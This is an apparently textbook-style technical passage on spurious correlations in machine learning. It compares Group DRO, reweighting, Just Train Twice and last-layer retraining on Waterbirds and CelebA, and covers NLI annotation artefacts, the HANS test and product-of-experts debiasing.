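In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. This makes scores for the rare groups more reliable, but it also makes tuning easier than usual, because a validation set drawn from the training images would have only a handful of waterbirds on land. Average accuracy on Waterbirds usually means the average of the four group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

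Some of the experiments below also use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

### Results by method

The table compares several methods on Waterbirds. Group reweighting gives every group the same total weight, while Group DRO repeatedly shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Group subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first network misclassified.

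The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues. The next four come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which compares its method with published results. All seven results are for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The last row shows the best result from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), which used a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on more data.

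| Method | Group labels on training images? | Use of group labels on validation images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Tuning | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | Tuning | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | Tuning | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| ERM, second comparison | No | None | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | Tuning | – | 89.1 |
| Just Train Twice | No | Tuning | 93.3 | 86.7 |
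| Last-layer retraining | No | Tuning and training the last layer | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, ConvNeXt Large | No | Tuning and training the last layer | – | 97.2 |

Every debiasing method in the table has higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, and all of them need at least some group labels. Average accuracy falls in every case where it is available. Compared with ERM in the same study, Group DRO gains 27.7 points in the worst group but loses 3.5 points on average. On 1,000 new images with the same group proportions as the training set, Group DRO would make about 65 errors, compared with about 30 for ERM.

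Small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 points, so its 1.5-point deficit to last-layer retraining could be due to chance. The ERM baseline also differs by 11 points between the two comparisons, even though the architecture is the same, so a method's gain over ERM depends a lot on who trained the baseline.

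These results date from 2019 to 2022, and newer methods may rank differently. But one method has already scored 97.2%, so later methods can improve on the best result by at most 2.8 points. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels, so some of the remaining errors may not be real.

### Group DRO step by step

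Group DRO stands for group distributionally robust optimisation. ERM minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas Group DRO minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest one. With $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, the objective is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Training on only the worst group at each step tends to be unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for every group and adjust the weights gradually. The weights start out equal and always sum to 1. Each update has four steps:

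1. The program picks a group $g$ at random and draws a training example from it.
2. It computes the loss $\ell$ on this example and multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. A high loss therefore increases the weight more.
3. It divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It updates the network with the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, so an example from a group with a high weight changes the network more.

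Suppose that waterbirds on land have a loss of 2, the other three groups each have a loss of 0.1, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. All four weights start at 0.25. After one update for waterbirds on land, their weight is 0.29 and the other weights are each 0.24. If the losses stayed the same and the program drew 20 examples from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.94. In practice, their loss falls as their weight grows, and the weights shift towards other groups.

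The extra bookkeeping increases training time by less than 5%. Group reweighting is even simpler. It divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so on Waterbirds an image of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. But group size is only a rough guide to difficulty. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, this reweighting reduced worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while Group DRO raised it to 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights can match the Group DRO solution. They also give an example with a non-convex loss, as neural networks have, where no set of fixed weights can match it.

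Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave group DRO 64 groups to balance instead of 4. Its worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% it reached with the correct labels but much higher than the 37.8% from ERM.

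### When the network fits every training image

Group DRO and reweighting both rely on some groups having a higher training loss than others. A large network can reduce the loss to almost zero on every training image, which leaves little loss to reweight. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in three training regimes that Sagawa and colleagues tested.

| Training | ERM, training images | ERM, test images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, test images |
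|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 epochs | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| One epoch only | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and an $\ell_2$ penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss to discourage large weights. The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one. Group DRO did best when early stopping or the strong penalty kept the network from fitting all the training images. On CelebA, both methods scored 41.1% with standard training, and early stopping raised Group DRO to 88.3%.

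The same restrictions made ERM much worse on Waterbirds. When a network cannot fit every training example, minimising the average loss leaves the 56 waterbirds on land poorly fitted. Regularisation therefore helps here only when combined with a loss that protects the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brings no improvement once the network fits the training data. Their CelebA result supports this, but on Waterbirds Group DRO still had a 17-point advantage over ERM after 300 epochs. It is unclear why the advantage lasted longer there.

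### Why the weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar effect when they weighted classes rather than groups. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. At first, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more images "dog". After 1,000 epochs, this difference disappeared for networks without regularisation. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%).

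Their explanation draws on earlier proofs for linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier $w$ gets every training example right. Scaling up $w$ reduces the cross-entropy loss further, so gradient descent keeps increasing $\|w\|$. Soudry and colleagues showed that the direction of $w$ approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The max-margin classifier depends on where the examples are, but not on how heavily the loss weights each one.

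A short calculation shows how the weights lose their influence. For an example at distance $\gamma$ on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is roughly $e^{-\|w\|\gamma}$ once $\|w\|\gamma$ is large. Counting that example $c$ times gives

$$c\,e^{-\|w\|\gamma} = e^{-\|w\|\left(\gamma - \frac{\ln c}{\|w\|}\right)}$$

Weighting an example by $c$ has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\ln c / \|w\|$. With a weight of 19, this distance is 0.29 when $\|w\|$ is 10 but only 0.003 when $\|w\|$ is 1,000. The distance shrinks towards zero as training continues and $\|w\|$ grows.

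This also helps explain which kinds of regularisation preserve the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that an $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the effect, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The $\ell_2$ penalty keeps $\|w\|$ small, so the weighting continues to matter, whereas dropout does not limit $\|w\|$. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not determine.

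The proofs cover linear models, while the experiments used deep non-linear ones. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides a formal account of the effect in deep learning. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that weighting has an effect early in training that later fades.

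But the effect can take a long time to fade. With BERT, a pretrained language model, Byrd and Lipton had to train for more than 100 epochs before models trained with heavy weights stabilized. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights may still have a large effect when training stops.

### Memorising the exceptions

The max-margin result explains why the weights stop mattering, but not why the network relies on the background. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large networks tend to learn solutions that require memorising as few training examples as possible.

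In the earlier example with 1,000 birds, the background rule gets only the 50 exceptions wrong, while the shape rule gets 10% of every group wrong. If each exception counts 19 times, a small network that can use only one of the two rules will use shape.

A large network can follow either rule and memorise the images that the rule gets wrong, for instance by recognising an unusual branch or a patch of noise. Both solutions then have no training errors, whatever weights the developer chose. They differ in how much the network must memorise:

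| Training set | Background rule: images to memorise | Shape rule: images to memorise |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 50 | 100 |
| All 1,000, with each exception counted 19 times | 50 | 100 |
| 25 images from each group | 50 | 10 |

With all 1,000 images, the background rule requires less memorisation, with or without the extra weight. Memorising 50 particular photographs doesn't help the network classify new birds, so it will still misclassify new waterbirds on land.

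Sagawa and colleagues make this precise in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and a very large number $N$ of noise features. Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the model can correct its prediction for one training example by putting weight on that example's noise pattern, with hardly any effect on the others. Each example it memorises this way adds to the squared length of the weight vector $w$. Among the classifiers that fit the training data with a given margin, gradient descent tends to find the one with the shortest $w$.

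If the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, the lengths compare as follows, where $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are constants and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the size of the noise:

$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The first grows with the number of minority examples $n_{\min}$, and the second with the total number of examples $n$. When minority examples are rare enough, the shortest classifier uses the spurious feature. Under these conditions, a sufficiently large model provably gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model with no noise features and suitable weights gets less than a quarter wrong.

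The theorem requires that no more than one example in 2,001 come from the minority, but the same pattern appeared in simulations where the minority made up 10% of examples. The pattern disappeared when the groups were the same size or the spurious feature was noisy enough. In those cases, larger models did better in the worst group too.

The study also varied model size on real images, always with group reweighting. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a fixed network, so these results do not show what happens when the whole network is trained.

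### Early stopping, regularisation and discarding data

Early stopping works because a network usually learns broad patterns before it memorises individual images. In the example with 1,000 birds, a reweighted network that relies on the background has a large loss until it memorises the exceptions, so training before that point moves it towards using shape. A strong $\ell_2$ penalty discourages memorisation because memorising each image requires larger weights.

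Small groups are still easier to overfit. In a Group DRO model with a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training reduces the loss on waterbirds on land further. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

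Discarding majority examples, by contrast, changes which rule requires less memorisation. With 25 birds from each group, the shape rule is wrong on 10 images and the background rule on 50. The groups don't have to be perfectly balanced. If the developer keeps all 50 exceptions and $n$ matching images, the shape rule requires memorising $0.1(n + 50)$ images, which is fewer than 50 whenever $n$ is below 450.

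Subsampling Waterbirds to 56 images per group leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, and subsampling CelebA leaves 3.4% of its training data. Still, in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a large network trained on the CelebA subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Byrd and Lipton also found that discarding examples from a class changed a fully trained network's predictions, while reweighting could not correct an imbalance.

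### Balancing classes instead of groups

Labels for the spurious feature are often unavailable, but a classification task always has class labels. Balancing the classes can help if the smallest group belongs to the smaller class. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to balance classes without group labels. Subsetting discards examples from the larger class, upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting gives the smaller class more weight in the loss.

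With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on the online comments in CivilComments fell sharply during training and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Upsampling the blond class shows the network the same 1,387 photographs of blond men repeatedly, and it eventually memorises them. Upweighting produces the same expected loss and failed in the same way.

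Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The difference comes from where the small groups are:

- In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class. Subsetting keeps all of them and discards people with other hair colours, so their share of the data rises from about 1% to about 3%.
- In Waterbirds, landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves only about 56 landbirds on water instead of 184.

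LaBonte and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two approaches, which discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. The mixture did better than all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting.

These experiments deliberately used long training without early stopping, about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. Well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent most of the collapse, but choosing when to stop usually requires group labels on validation data. The experiments also complicate the conclusion that larger models are worse for minority groups, because among pretrained networks with suitable class balancing, larger ones generally had higher worst-group accuracy.

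### Just Train Twice

Another way to avoid labelling the training images is to infer which ones are exceptions from a network's mistakes. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in two stages. They first train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second network with a higher weight $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ on those examples:

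$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{up}} & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example with 1,000 birds, a first network that follows the background rule misclassifies exactly the 50 exceptions. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$, the second network trains with the same example weights as in group reweighting, without any background labels. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and $E$ is empty. If it uses shape instead of background, $E$ consists of birds that are hard to make out, most of them on matching backgrounds.

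Averaged over four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues also found that group labels on the validation data were essential for choosing $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the length of the first stage.

Just Train Twice depends on its first network learning the shortcut early. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with SpuCoSun, an image dataset with two versions. Networks learn the spurious feature easily in the first version and more slowly in the second, where it is more varied. Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 63.5% on the first version and 55.8% on the second. Last-layer retraining, which does not have to guess the groups,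 scored 68.2% and 67.3%. However, EIIL, which also infers groups, scored 64.4% and 65.9%, so the problem does not affect all such methods equally.

### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far train the whole network differently. Kirichenko and colleagues leave ERM unchanged and replace only the final layer, a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. They train a network on all the training data with ERM, without using group labels.
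2. They discard its final linear layer and keep the rest, which converts each image into a list of features.
3. They compute these features for held-out images, with the same number from each group.
4. They train a new linear classifier on the features, using logistic regression with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant ones.

They repeat the fourth step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

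The method can work only if the network has learned the core features despite relying on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ERM networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Share of training images with matching background | Worst group, original test images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

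Even the network trained without any exceptions classified birds well once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. The example with 1,000 birds is additive in the same way in log-odds. A waterbird's shape contributes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of "waterbird", and a land background contributes $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ against it, so the background outweighs the shape. On balanced data, the best weight for the background is zero, and the shape still contributes 2.2.

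### What Group DRO changes in a network

If ERM already learns good features, Group DRO may work mainly because it learns a better final layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by training networks with both methods and then retraining the last layer of each on balanced data.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 91.1 |
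| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6 | 90.0 |

Group DRO was almost 22 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds before the last layer was retrained, and about equal to it afterwards. Across six image and text datasets, no debiasing method improved on ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Retraining also restored the performance of Group DRO networks that had trained for too long. These networks seem to have shifted weight to spurious features in their last layer without losing the core features.

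The accuracy comparison with Group DRO is not quite even, because last-layer retraining also learns from the validation images. The Waterbirds validation set is 20% of CUB's official training images, or about 1,200. If it has the same mix of species as the training set, it contains about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Last-layer retraining therefore uses fewer group labels in total than Group DRO, but more examples from the rarest group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on images the network had already seen worked considerably worse.

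### How much depends on pretraining

Waterbirds may exaggerate how well ERM learns core features, because the networks usually start from ImageNet weights and may already recognise birds. Izmailov and colleagues measured this by retraining the last layer of networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds:

| Network and pretraining data | Last layer only (%) | Whole network trained on Waterbirds first (%) |
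|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | 94.0 | 94.3 |

ERM on Waterbirds raised the smaller network's worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points and barely raised the larger network's. ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, has classes for many of the bird types in Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features.

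Networks that started from random weights were not competitive with pretrained ones on Waterbirds or on satellite images, even after last-layer retraining. The disadvantage was much smaller on CelebA, perhaps because it has far more training images.

Pretraining is not always necessary, though. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on stacked pairs of images like those that Shah and colleagues used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the simple top image predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, retraining the last layer recovered the harder bottom image almost perfectly. When the top image predicted the label perfectly, retraining still worked if the bottom image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. ERM can therefore fail to learn a core feature if it is much harder than the shortcut and the training data contain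 no exceptions to the shortcut.

### Augmentation and other shifts

Augmentation can also affect how well a network learns core features. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with several standard augmentations and then retrained the last layer. AugMix gave the best result, although training without augmentation was almost as good. Random erasing made the result worse. The researchers suspect that the erased rectangle often covers the whole bird, which is small, but rarely the whole background, so the network has to rely on the background more often.

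Retraining the last layer helps only with features that the new training data randomise. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The network's accuracy improved considerably on other images with unusual backgrounds, but only slightly on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where the shift is mostly in style. When they used a mixture of ordinary and style-transferred images, which weakens the link between texture and label, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 74.5%.

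Last-layer retraining has more mixed results on specialised images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations. In a balanced dataset, a spurious feature no longer helps predict the label, but if the network's features mix it with the core feature, a new linear layer may not be able to separate the two.

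## Natural language inference: annotation artefacts and counterfactual examples

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences in its two main datasets, and their habits left artefacts that let a classifier predict the label without comparing the sentences. Debiasing makes a model rely less on a known artefact but usually lowers its ordinary accuracy slightly. Using larger pretrained models without debiasing produced bigger gains on the test used to measure this reliance. Editing examples by hand so that their labels change also weakens artefacts, but it has not reliably improved models' performance on new data.

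### Clues in the second sentence

Each example consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. The Stanford dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs, and its successor MultiNLI has about 430,000 from a wider range of genres. For both, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The SNLI instructions illustrated this with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

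- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." This replaces specific words with general ones.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This adds a plausible purpose.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." This gives the dogs an incompatible activity.

Many crowd workers seem to have used similar strategies to write hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, mentions of causes and purposes with neutral, and words such as "nobody" and "never" with contradiction. Length was also associated with the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

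To measure how well these clues predict the label, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. Without the premise, it could not do the task as intended. The table compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

| Test set | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 53.9 | 35.4 |
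| MultiNLI, new genres | 52.3 | 35.2 |

The artefacts were almost as useful on new genres as on familiar ones, presumably because the workers had followed the same procedure for both, so a natural shift in genre would not have exposed the shortcut.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This suggests the model relied on the artefacts, but the gap may overstate how much. Examples with wrong or debatable labels are more likely to end up in the hard set, and even a model that ignored the artefacts would do worse on those.

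Training only on the hard examples would not solve the problem. If a developer removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue for those labels. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on data that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so text from different models seems to share patterns that differ from those in crowd workers' text.

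### Word overlap and the HANS test

Another shortcut is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. A hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is usually an entailment, perhaps because workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses fit this pattern, compared with 0.2% of the others.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for detecting reliance on this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. HANS contains 1,000 examples generated from each of 30 sentence templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. The table shows one example of each shortcut failing, and BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

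| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, entailed examples (%) | BERT, non-entailed examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
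| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT was right on 84% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs but only about 55% of HANS, where a model that always answers "entailment" would score 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, so the examples are fairly hard for people too, but their errors were evenly divided between the two answers, unlike the models' one-sided errors.

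The training data seem to be the main cause. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn them as a separate pattern and keep the shortcut. BERT was wrong on every example that swapped subject and object (such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators"), although earlier work had shown that it can tell subjects from objects well enough for other tasks. BERT probably had not learned from MultiNLI that this difference matters for inference.

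### Training on examples like the test

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs from the HANS templates to the 392,702 in MultiNLI. This lowered the share of entailments among pairs with full overlap from 89% to about 53%, so overlap barely predicted the label. After this training, BERT scored 100% on HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI (84.4%, compared with 84.1% before).

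This is targeted augmentation, but the perfect score partly reflects training on the same templates used in the test. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six templates out of training and testing on those. The results varied widely. BERT trained without examples like "Probably the artists saw the authors" still recognised 84% of the time that such a sentence does not entail "The artists saw the authors", up from 8% with MultiNLI alone.

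On passive sentences, however, BERT apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to give every passive the label it had seen with passives in training. When every passive in the training data entailed its hypothesis, BERT's accuracy was 0% on passives that did not entail theirs. In the reverse case, its accuracy was 0% on passives that did.

The added examples also helped with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS does not include. On short sentences where the hypothesis did not follow, accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, but on long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%. Augmentation can help with new types of sentence, but it works best on those that resemble the added examples.

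### Product of experts step by step

A second remedy changes the training objective and requires no new examples. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a product of experts, a way of combining two models by multiplying their probabilities:

1. They train a small bias-only model that sees nothing but the shortcut. For HANS, its inputs include whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise and how similar the remaining words are.
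2. They freeze this model and record its label probabilities $b$ for every training example.
3. They train the main model, which sees both sentences and gives probabilities $p$. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, but they compute it on the combined prediction

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

4. They discard the bias-only model and use $p$ alone on test examples.

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and the softmax rescales the products so that they sum to 1.

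Suppose nine in ten training pairs with full overlap are entailments, which is roughly true of MultiNLI. The bias-only model then gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on all of them. If the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the products are 0.45 for entailment and 0.05 for non-entailment, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is then 0.11 for a typical pair, which is an entailment ($-\ln 0.9$), and 2.30 for an exception ($-\ln 0.1$), whereas ordinary training would give 0.69 for both.

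An example's pull on the main model's entailment score is the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the probability used in the loss. The table compares the total pull of nine typical pairs, which raise the score, with the pull of one exception, which lowers it.

| Main model's probability of entailment | Ordinary training: nine typical pairs | Ordinary training: one exception | Product of experts: nine typical pairs | Product of experts: one exception |
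|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

In ordinary training, the typical pairs outweigh the exceptions until the main model's prediction reaches 0.9, by which point it has learned the shortcut. With the product of experts, the two groups already balance when the main model predicts 0.5, and a main model that starts at 0.9 moves back towards 0.5. Using overlap then no longer reduces the loss, so the main model can improve only by using features that separate the exceptions from the typical pairs, such as who paid whom.

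The method assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut carries no further information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by adding artificial tokens to MultiNLI. One token usually matched the label, and a second showed when the first was random and should be ignored. When the first token was random, the debiased model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned about 33%. The debiased model had learned to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes during training, and it continued to do so at test time, when the bias-only model was no longer used.

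Their solution, learned-mixin, replaces $\log b$ with $g(x)\log b$, where the network learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each input. This removed the over-correction, but the network can also set $g(x)$ close to zero and learn the shortcut itself. A further version adds a penalty to discourage this.

### Gains on HANS and losses on MultiNLI

Clark and colleagues compared these methods with a simpler one that weights each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The table shows the results for BERT.

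| Training | HANS (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0 | 84.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2 | 84.0 |

The product of experts gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected, because overlap does help predict the label on MultiNLI. Simple reweighting did better on both tests, but it depends on having enough exceptions. In another artificial test, a token almost always ruled out one of the three labels, which left very few exceptions to reweight. Reweighting raised accuracy without the token's help from 68.1% to 70.4%, while the product of experts raised it to 77.3%.

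The differences between methods on HANS are not very reliable. Clark and colleagues found high variance between runs, and their ordinary BERT scored about 7 points higher than McCoy and colleagues' did, a larger difference than the gain from the product of experts. Clark and colleagues also used test set results to choose the strength of the penalty in the last row, so that figure is probably too favourable.

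Building a bias-only model requires knowing the shortcut. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a weak general-purpose model instead, assuming that it will mostly learn shortcuts. The main model then learns from the weak model's errors, much as the second network in Just Train Twice learns from those of the first.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that accuracy on SNLI fell by 0.20 points when the researchers removed the product of experts from their model. Debiasing therefore does not always lower in-distribution accuracy, but the difference is very small. It is also weak evidence about artefacts, since SNLI's test set contains the same ones as its training set.

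### Debiased models can encode the shortcut more strongly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing a model makes the shortcut easier to extract from its features. They took the features that a fine-tuned BERT passes to its final layer and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether a premise-hypothesis pair has the shortcut property, such as the hypothesis being an unbroken stretch of the premise.

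They used compression to measure how easily the probe could do this. Sending the answers for a balanced set of pairs takes one bit per pair. If the receiver can use the features to predict the answers, fewer bits are needed, and compression is the original total divided by the reduced one. A value of 1 means the features don't help, and 4 means a quarter of a bit per pair is enough.

The table shows results for models trained on MultiNLI. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by $(1-b_y)^\gamma$, where $b_y$ is the bias model's probability for the correct label. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the weights that Clark and colleagues used for reweighting.

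| Model | Accuracy on HANS examples where this shortcut fails (%) | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | – | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Product of experts, overlap features as bias model | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, very small BERT as bias model | 57.6 | 4.7 |

The shortcut was easiest to detect in the models that relied on it least. Raising $\gamma$, which strengthens the debiasing, also raised compression. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the individual values are imprecise. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) later found the same effect for every debiasing method it tested except its own.

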